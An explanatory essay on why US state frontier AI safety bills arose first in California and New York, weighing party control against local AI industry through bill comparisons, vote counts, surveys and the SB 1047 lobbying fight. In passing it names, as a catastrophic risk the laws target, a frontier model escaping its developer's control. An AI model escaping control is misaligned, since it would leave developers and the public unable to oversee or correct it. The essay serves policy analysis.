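# Why US frontier AI safety bills began in California and New York: party or local industry

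## What frontier AI safety bills are and where they have appeared

Frontier AI safety bills are US state bills that aim to prevent catastrophic harm by placing duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models, known as frontier models, underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The bills respond to concerns that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a crippling cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. California enacted the first frontier law in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed no equivalent, so any binding safety duties that American frontier developers have at home come from the states. The Trump administration has opposed state laws of this kind.

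Democrats govern both California and New York, and both states are centres of the technology business and of the investors and press around it. Either fact might explain their lead on frontier AI bills. The party explanation is that these bills arise where Democrats govern because Democrats favour regulating industry. The industry explanation is that they arise where there are frontier labs (the companies that train frontier models), their backers and the reporters who cover them. A third explanation, diffusion, is that the bills arise mainly because advocates find a willing sponsor in one state and legislators elsewhere copy the result. Testing any of these requires first deciding which bills count, since state legislators file hundreds of AI bills and very few of them concern catastrophe.

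### What the bills require

A frontier bill centres on a safety framework that the developer must write and publish, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary. The framework must state which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what test result it would treat as too dangerous, what it would do then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. The developer must also assess its models for these dangers and take steps to reduce them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds these duties in all six of the state bills it examines. California's SB 53 also requires a transparency report on each model that a developer releases, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

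The three enacted laws let each developer decide how much risk is too much, then make that limit harder for the developer to ignore. In Illinois, for instance, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's framework is a violation, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and any later one as much as $3 million. New York has the same scale of fines.

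Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens death or serious injury. For Illinois, CSIS reports a deadline of 15 days and Davis Wright Tremaine reports 72 hours. The law firm's figure is probably more reliable because the firm worked from the final bill. Most of the bills also bar developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, though New York's legislators removed that protection before their bill became law.

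Two thresholds determine who must comply. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties, including the published framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models over the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

The three enacted laws also set a threshold for harm. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The table below compares the main bills,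 using information from CSIS and Davis Wright Tremaine.

| Bill | Who is covered | Catastrophic harm | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Required | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Models over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Optional | Yes |
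| New York RAISE Act (2026 text) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Optional | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Required from 2028 | Yes |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Optional | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Developers spending over $5 million on a model and $100 million on computing in a year | 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Required | Yes |

Unlike the other bills, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have applied to operators of the computing clusters on which developers train models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that drafters in several states then shifted from liability towards transparency, and the three laws now in force or about to take effect are all transparency laws.

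### A small part of state AI legislation

Most state AI bills deal with harms that affect people one at a time. Colorado's SB 205 of 2024, the best-known law on algorithmic discrimination, covers systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and it binds both the businesses that build these systems and those that use them. Deepfake bills cover content such as faked sexual images or fabricated speeches by candidates. Chatbot bills govern how a system behaves towards its users, especially children. Frontier bills regulate the company that trained the underlying model, whatever product the model is used in. They address harms on the scale of 50 deaths in one incident, far larger than even a grave case such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself.

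Other kinds of AI bill are far more common than frontier safety bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, classified 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private companies. Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of the classification, or about six or seven bills, and a separate AI safety category made up another 5.4%. Automated decisions in high-risk settings accounted for 11.7%. MultiState counted 1,102 AI bills of every sort in 2025, including 320 on deepfakes and a dozen, or about 1.1%, on AI safety in nine states. Early in 2026, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 bills on chatbots, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

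Frontier bills are a tiny share of AI bills, whichever total is used. Findings about AI bills in general may therefore not apply to them, because a party or state that produces many deepfake bills may have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

### The bills by state

The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) is the broadest list of recent frontier bills. On 3 March 2026 it showed 55 active entries on the private sector's use and development of AI, of which 13, in ten states, had provisions aimed only at frontier, foundation or general-purpose models. The table below includes the principal bill from eight of those states, plus California's two bills, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois bill that became law and a later New Jersey bill. A trifecta means that one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the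 legislature, and the column shows who controlled them while the bill was under consideration. The tracker doesn't list sponsors, so the sponsor's party is undetermined for the Tennessee and Virginia bills.

| State and bill | Sponsor's party | Party control | Frontier lab headquarters | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Veto, September 2024 |
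| California SB 53 (2025) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | As above | Law, 29 September 2025 |
| New York A 6453 / S 6953, RAISE Act (2025) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | None | Law, 19 December 2025; new text March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 (2025) | Republican | Divided: Republican House, Democratic Senate and governor | None | Not law |
| Massachusetts S 2630 (2025) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | None | Not law |
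| Vermont H 341 (2025) | Democrat | Divided: Democratic legislature, Republican governor | None | Active in March 2026; no frontier law since |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | None | Law, 27 May 2026; whistleblower protection only |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | None | Law, 6 July 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Republican | Republican trifecta | None | Active in March 2026; no frontier law since |
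| Nebraska LB 1083 (2026) | Elected without party label | Republican governor and majority in a single, officially nonpartisan chamber | None | Active in March 2026; no frontier law since |
| Tennessee HB 1898 (2026) | — | Republican trifecta | None, but xAI has data centres in Memphis | Active in March 2026; no frontier law since |
| Virginia HB 713 / SB 365 (2026) | — | Democratic trifecta | None | Active in March 2026; no frontier law since |
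| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 (2026) | Democrat | Democratic trifecta | None | In committee, no vote |

Some of these are only partly frontier bills. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills cover child safety as well as catastrophic risk, and would also require developers to publish a plan for protecting children. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note that Vermont's H 341 mixes frontier rules with rules on automated decisions. The IAPP grid lists a single duty for Virginia's pair of bills, compared with three or more for most of the others. A stricter definition would shorten the list, most of all in states where Republicans govern.

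The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier laws, and most other sources agree. The text of MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois as about to become the third state, but the caption to its map lists New Jersey instead of Illinois. The caption is surely a mistake, because the map's data run to May 2026 and New Jersey had no frontier law then. New Jersey's A 5275, which would require certain AI developers to file disclosures with the attorney general, reached the Assembly only on 15 June (FastDemocracy, *A 5275*, 2026), and its Senate companion bill dates from 11 June (LegiScan, *NJ A5275*, 2026). The state still had no frontier law in October, when an Assembly committee discussed the bill on the 19th without voting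 on it (Seewald, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, 2026).

Connecticut's SB 5 is best counted as a partial frontier law, alongside full ones in three other states. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists frontier model governance among the act's subjects. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) puts the frontier provisions under one heading, the protection of employees who report catastrophic risks. The act borrows definitions from the California and New York laws, but its main requirement is that large developers set up an anonymous internal channel for warnings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that it requires no published framework, transparency report or incident reporting.

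### Introduction, strictness and enactment

A single legislator can introduce a bill, but enacting it requires a majority in each chamber (usually two) and the governor's consent, and the bill may lose much of its content before then. Where a legislator introduces a frontier bill, how demanding the bill is, and whether it passes are therefore separate matters, and the same cause can affect them differently. For example, a cluster of frontier labs might well alert a local legislator to the technology's dangers, but it also supplies the lobbyists who get the bill weakened or killed.

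For state AI bills of all kinds, counting only introductions would overstate how much law Democratic states make. Democrats introduced more than 75% of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that governors signed. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that New York, New Jersey and California have introduced the most AI bills and that many of these do not advance.

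New York enacted its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 but settled how strict it would be in 2026, largely by reference to California's law. Legislators introduced the act on 27 March 2025 and passed it on 12 June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the timeline in BillTrack50 (2025). She signed on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, published on the New York State Senate's website, replaces the entire article that the original act created. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the result as closely aligned with California's law.

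CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals have failed, while those close to what companies already do have passed. SB 1047 fits this pattern, as do the outside audits that legislators wrote into SB 53 and RAISE and later removed. Illinois is an exception, and an important one because there are only three full laws. Its audit requirement survived in a bill that passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

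### Where the frontier labs are

At the end of 2026, most American frontier labs have their headquarters in California. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google (which owns Google DeepMind) is in Mountain View, and Meta is in Menlo Park. California also has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to the trade publication Built In.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is an awkward case. Elon Musk's company grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, but SpaceX, another of his companies, took it over in February 2026, and SpaceX has its headquarters at Starbase in South Texas. If a lab's home is the state of its headquarters, then Texas has been home to a frontier lab since that date, even though much of xAI's work has gone on in Palo Alto and in data centres around Memphis. Washington State has Microsoft and Amazon. Both train large models of their own, and they are better known in this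 field as the financiers and hosts of OpenAI and Anthropic.

New York can be called a centre of the AI business, but for different reasons than California. It has no frontier lab headquarters, but Google runs a large operation in Manhattan, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the city. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's main investors, is a New York firm. The city also has the banks that raise money for data centres and the newsrooms of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg.

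Because of that difference, the industry explanation depends on what "industry" means. If it means headquarters, New York is a counterexample. If it also includes offices, investors and newspapers, New York fits, but so might Massachusetts or Washington State, and neither has a frontier law. The party explanation fits California and New York more easily, because Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in each. But it must account for a Democratic governor's veto of SB 1047, and it doesn't explain why these two states acted before the others under full Democratic control.

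The first two enactments, in California and New York, fit both the party and the industry explanations, so they cannot decide between them. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* cites the presence of major AI developers as what makes California an attractive place to set rules. But a Democrat wrote the state's SB 53, a Democratic legislature passed it and a Democratic governor signed it. Separating the two causes would require a state with only one of them. California has both, and so does New York if local industry is defined generously enough to include it. New York is also not a fully independent second case, because its law now follows California's text.

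## The case that party explains the pattern

The argument for party is that Democrats have long been generally more willing than Republicans to regulate business, and a Democratic trifecta can usually pass its members' bills without Republican votes. Republican leaders tend to treat AI rules as a burden on innovation and a handicap in the race with China. On this view, it is not a coincidence that all three states with frontier AI laws have Democratic trifectas.

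The bluntest proponents of the party explanation oppose the bills. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank the R Street Institute, write that Democratic state legislators "prefer to push the old Biden regulatory vision". In an earlier R Street piece, *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* (2025), Thierer attributed the frontier bills in California and New York to progressive legislators with "amorphous safety concerns". Both pieces treat frontier bills and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as parts of one programme, which is open to doubt. Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver makes a more measured version of the argument in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (2025). Langehennig writes that the parties'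 approaches to AI follow their traditional national positions, with Republicans favouring minimal regulation and Democrats favouring early regulation with ethical safeguards.

Party could produce the pattern in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Legislators may act on their own ideology, which would affect who files frontier bills and how strict those bills are. The majority party also controls the legislative agenda, so its leaders can bring a bill to a vote or let it die, whatever other members think of it. National leaders, especially a president, can also signal to state legislators which side their party is on.

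### Who files AI bills

Like Gluck and colleagues, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) found that Democrats filed more AI bills than Republicans. In *How different states are approaching AI*, they used Brookings Institution data to analyse 260 measures that state legislators had introduced in 2025 by 27 June. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans 84, and the two parties jointly 3. Republicans hold more state legislative seats (about 54% to the Democrats' 45% in late 2021), so the gap is wider per legislator, at roughly five measures for every hundred Democrats and two for every hundred Republicans.

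However, the count covers AI bills of every kind. The largest groups dealt with sexual images (53 bills) and elections (33), and Dawson and colleagues do not list catastrophic risk among the main themes. They do say that sweeping bills with strict obligations on developers or businesses came mostly from Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey, while Republican-led states often preferred lighter regulation. The party explanation predicts this pattern, but Dawson and colleagues give no figures for it.

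Ideology may not be the only cause of the gap in filing. Langehennig compared AI bills from the 2023–24 sessions in 43 states with a standard index of legislative professionalism, which reflects how well a legislature pays its members, how much staff it has and how long it sits. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, including those of California, New York and Massachusetts. Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Full-time legislators with staff are better placed to write technical bills than part-time ones, whatever their views on regulation. There are exceptions, such as Texas, which ranked 24th for professionalism but 7th for AI bills. But California and New York have both Democratic control and highly professional legislatures, so counting bills cannot separate the effects of the two.

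### What legislators believe

A survey measures ideology more directly than a count of bills does. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to answer questions about AI policy. Only 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%, and none was in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, so the figures for Democrats are based on about 43 people.

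| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Governments should monitor and give incentives, without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
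| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The two parties were about equally worried about AI in general but differed over what government should do. Besides the gap on formal regulation, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up government's own AI capacity and expertise. When asked to rank seven groups by how much policymakers should listen to them, Republicans placed private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics and international bodies.

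On other questions, party made little difference. About 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant gap between the parties. The parties also did not differ significantly on a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of legislators said they would support. Risk assessment is at the core of a frontier bill, but a sample this small could easily miss a true difference of ten points. Jacobson and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many answers. The main dimension ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, and accounted for 54% of the variation. Party was not prominent in that dimension but appeared in the second, which accounted for 21%.

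Members of Congress now look much more divided than these state legislators did. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (2026), a journalist at the Washington news outlet NOTUS sorted 256 members by their public statements and sponsored bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans appeared generally positive towards AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical, with fewer than 15% of either party on the opposite side. "I want a more permissive environment in regulation," said Troy Downing, a Republican from Montana. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after the journalist asked members to check her labels. She also counted sponsoring AI safeguards as a sign of being critical of AI, so her results don't cleanly separate dislike of the technology from a wish to regulate it.

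### When AI bills divide the parties

A legislator who dislikes regulation in a questionnaire may still vote for a particular bill. To see when the parties split, Jacobson and colleagues studied the committee hearings, floor debates and votes on four AI laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four "partisan triggers". The first is how sponsors define the problem, since a bill about racial bias revives an old dispute while one about an opaque "black box" does not. The second is the choice of policy tool, because legislators often agree on disclosure but disagree about anything that looks like a larger government. The third is which stakeholders take part, particularly if business groups face civil rights groups. The fourth is the bill's policy area, because a bill on policing or insurance takes on the existing politics of that area. A sponsor can sometimes choose the area with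 the most favorable politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

Idaho's 2019 law concerned algorithms that help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. An early version required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and it only narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor then agreed to drop that requirement but still require public access to how the algorithms work, and a heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously. It helped that the bail insurers' trade association, whose members stood to lose business to the algorithms, played a central part in drafting the bill.

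A 2019 Illinois law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

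Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022 Colorado temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying facial recognition systems. This measure was stronger but won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which had little lobbying experience.

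Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI policy was bipartisan at first and became more partisan as lobbying became better organised and legislators moved from soft tools to stronger ones. Their cases support this only in part. Illinois moved from agreement towards division, but Colorado moved from division towards agreement within a year. Their survey and cases end in 2022, before any legislator had filed a frontier bill. They also studied only enacted laws, so they could not observe bills that party conflict had killed.

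The four triggers give mixed results when applied to frontier bills. Neither party has a settled position on whether an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, which ought to make agreement easier. A published safety framework is a fairly soft requirement, but an outside audit or a mandatory shutdown capability is stricter, and the developers who must comply are now experienced lobbyists.

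Votes on California's bills suggest that division can grow as a bill advances. The Senate first voted 37 to 0 for SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Republicans held ten of the 40 seats, so at least seven of them voted for it. The bill later incorporated recommendations from a working group Newsom had convened, whose final report came out in June 2025. By September the votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 had a similar history, passing the Senate by 32 to 1 in May 2024 and the Assembly by 48 to 15 that August, according to CalMatters (2024).

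But neither bill split legislators strictly along party lines. In each chamber, fewer members voted against SB 53 than there were Republicans. Devon Mathis, a Republican Assembly member, spoke in favour of SB 1047, saying "It's time that Big Tech plays by some kind of a rule" (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, 2024). Opposition from AI companies, more than ideology, might also explain the later votes against both bills.

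### Control of the agenda

California's Republicans could not have stopped SB 53, because Democrats held three quarters of the seats in each chamber. A trifecta makes the most difference where the parties disagree, as they did over insurance in Colorado. It made less difference in Illinois, where the frontier bill passed the House with no votes against. Democrats there needed their majority to bring the bill to the floor but hardly needed it to pass the bill.

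Party leaders who control the agenda can also block bills, including those from their own side. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted a law giving parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots (AI systems that keep up a continuing relationship with the user). The Republican House refused to advance it. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a matter for the federal government, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). In California, Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed his own party's SB 1047. One party controlled the government in both states, but each bill failed because one powerful member of that party objected.

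A trifecta is the weakest of the three mechanisms on its own. It lets a party pass a frontier bill but doesn't give the party a reason to want one. That reason has to come from the legislators' own beliefs, from national leaders or from outside the party.

### Signals from national leaders

The Florida speaker's remark shows how national politics can influence a state legislature. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. The White House later sent Utah's legislators a memo opposing a frontier bill there. Members of Congress from both parties also consider the president influential. "The president's leadership is critical," the California Republican Vince Fong told NOTUS. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, blamed Trump's hands-off approach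 for setting back bipartisan work on AI.

In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues predict that these signals will increasingly lead states to act either as "passengers", which follow the Trump administration's priorities, or as "bulwarks", which work against them. They also suggest that the administration's push for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. But the RAISE Act was already before the legislature when House Republicans proposed the moratorium in May 2025. The threat of preemption may have helped the bill become law, but it did not prompt the filing.

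Timing is a problem for this mechanism more generally. SB 1047 passed California's legislature in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so opposition to Trump's AI policy cannot have inspired it. Thierer's account fits SB 1047 better, since he sees Democratic states as continuing Biden's agenda, which included a long executive order on AI. Trump's most direct attack on the idea of catastrophic risk came in September 2026, after all three states had enacted their frontier laws. He called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

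Republicans do not always follow the president's signal, either. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Solender describes several bipartisan bills in Congress, including one from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that his chamber would not act before the November elections, and warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Individual Republicans can dissent from the president with fairly little political risk, but a bill needs the support of the leaders who schedule votes.

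### The objection from chatbot laws

The main objection to the party explanation is that Republican states do regulate AI companies. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) reports that six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican ones enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in the first half of 2026. Most of these laws require the operator to warn users that the chatbot is not human, and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. They are mandates on private technology companies, which Republicans supposedly resist. Brennen also found that 61% of states with Republican trifectas had enacted at least one AI law on any subject by July, compared with 69% of those with Democratic trifectas.

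Some conservatives also reject the partisan picture. In *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, Hayden (2026), who writes for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, disputes the White House's talk of "woke" laws from Democratic states. The institute examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 set specific rules for developers or deployers. Twelve states, a few of them Republican, had passed those 33 laws. The political scientist David Primo says big tech has "scrambled the typical ideological alignments" (quoted in WBHM, *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states*, 2026).

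Party does not govern AI regulation as a whole, but a defender of the party explanation can reply that frontier bills differ from chatbot bills in ways that matter to Republicans. Protecting children is already a Republican cause, though the parties differ over means, and Brennen notes that Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Catastrophic risk has no comparable place in Republican politics. A frontier law also requires a state government that can receive reports of safety incidents and judge whether a developer has followed its own framework. Government expertise in AI was one of the subjects on which Jacobson and colleagues found the parties furthest apart. Finally, Trump's executive order named child safety among the areas that federal law should leave to the states, so a Republican legislator could support a chatbot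 bill, but not a frontier bill, without defying the president.

The record of enactment is consistent with this reply. "Blue states are slowly advancing frontier model regulation," Brennen writes, and no state with a Republican trifecta has passed a frontier law. The evidence on beliefs supports it less. Republicans in Illinois voted for a frontier bill despite its outside audits, though as a minority they could not have blocked it, so their votes may be weaker evidence of what they would do in power. In Congress, Republican-written AI bills tend to focus more on how companies develop and deploy the underlying models than on how individuals use AI, according to Nicastro (2026), in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. One would expect the reverse if Republicans objected in principle to regulating developers. The president's signal, backed by Republican leaders' control of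 the agenda, probably explains more of the difference between chatbot and frontier laws than ideology does.

Frontier laws may also be at an earlier stage than companion chatbot laws. The same two Democratic states, California and New York, enacted the first two chatbot laws in 2025, and states with Republican trifectas followed within a year. At the end of 2025, an observer could easily have concluded that Republicans would not pass such laws.

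## The case that the local AI industry explains the pattern

The local AI industry can explain two facts that party control cannot. The first frontier bill came from a senator who represents San Francisco, and other Democrats did much to stop it. In 2023 few state legislators had any reason to think about catastrophic risk from AI unless someone who worked on the technology raised it with them, and many of the people who could do so lived around San Francisco Bay. The executives and investors who stood to lose from regulation lived there too, and some of them knew the governor personally. On this view, a local industry makes it more likely that a legislator will introduce a frontier bill and less likely that a strict one will become law.

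### How the idea reached a San Francisco senator

Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote both of California's bills, has described their origin in several interviews. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI law, he recalled that people at AI labs and some startup founders had asked him to talk about safety. He went to dinners and salons where guests worried that the labs were bound only by voluntary pledges. He gave much the same account to Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, and dated the first gatherings to early 2023. Wiener has an interest in presenting the legislation as an idea from inside the industry, since that makes it look less hostile. But his critics did not dispute that the meetings took place. They complained, as Frazier put it to him, that he had listened to only one side of the debate about safety.

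Supporters of SB 1047 often worked for AI companies that did not want it. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. Of those four companies, only Anthropic leaned in its favour. Wiener also said that lab employees and other tech workers stopped him in the street to thank him, and that polls found more support for the bill among tech workers than among the general public. A senator from almost any other district would have met few such constituents. Even in San Francisco, he admitted, AI mattered less to voters than housing.

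Senator Scott Wiener also had experts nearby. He consulted the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, before publishing an outline of the bill in September 2023, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, became one of SB 1047's three co-sponsors. These are safety organisations rather than AI companies, so their influence also fits the diffusion explanation, but they settled near the labs for some of the same reasons as the labs' staff. Local knowledge did not extend to the whole legislature. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry.

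The evidence for local press attention is much weaker. *TIME*, a national magazine based in New York, had the exclusive on the 2023 outline. Wiener recalled near silence for about three months after he filed SB 1047 in February 2024, until some large accounts on X attacked it. Bay Area reporters covered the fight that followed but don't seem to have started it.

Some Californians also believed that the home of the industry had a special duty or power to regulate it. In 2023, Wiener's office noted that the state had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, and quoted Roy Bahat, head of the venture capital fund Bloomberg Beta, who thought this gave California a critical role. After SB 53 became law, Wiener himself argued that a state that dominates innovation should also lead on safety. Legislators may act on the belief that the labs' location gives California extra power, whether or not it does.

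### The industry divides over SB 1047

Wiener's outline, SB 294, was an "intent bill", which announces a plan but cannot advance until its author supplies the full text. It already proposed safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm and a public computing cluster for researchers. He sent a link to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and told Frazier and colleagues that he got very little response. Some people who saw a draft of SB 1047 before he filed it called it reasonable but later opposed it. In Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, he said he had spent nearly a year in meetings and had changed the draft in response to people in AI, including some who wanted faster development. An industry this close to the author could influence the bill from the start, but much of it did not try until the bill was moving.

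According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, the first version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. It would also have created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it could not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes. The company mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a science for the state to prescribe what a good safety plan contained. It proposed that developers write and publish their own plans, and that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan contributed to it.

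Wiener accepted many of the requests in mid-August. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and what it had proposed. The table compares six of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with the law California eventually enacted.

| Provision | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
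|---|---|---|---|
| New state regulator | Abolish | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency | None |
| Enforcement before any harm | Only for a missing plan, false statements about it or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for breaking the transparency rules or the developer's own framework |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Take the quality of the safety plan into account | Included | No new liability |
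| Checks by cloud providers on large customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Only for false statements or breaches of the plan | Broader than requested | Also covers specific and substantial dangers |

Anthropic's second letter was a cautious endorsement at best. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. On the same day, 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters for the federal government, and that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to PYMNTS's *California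 Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill could make the state unfavourable for AI development. Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill.

Investors were among the bill's strongest opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator both condemned it publicly. The Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent local employers, signed a joint letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led another coalition that asked for a veto, objecting to unrealistic guarantees and to liability "regardless of culpability". Many of these groups had no frontier model and would have had no direct duties under the bill.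 They feared it would discourage Meta and others from releasing models that startups could build on, or that its costs would spread beyond the developers it regulated.

Opposition grew even as the bill became weaker. One senator opposed it in the first Senate vote, and nine did when the Senate voted again after the August amendments, according to Bustamante. Lobbying and publicity in the three months between the votes are a likelier cause than the bill's text.

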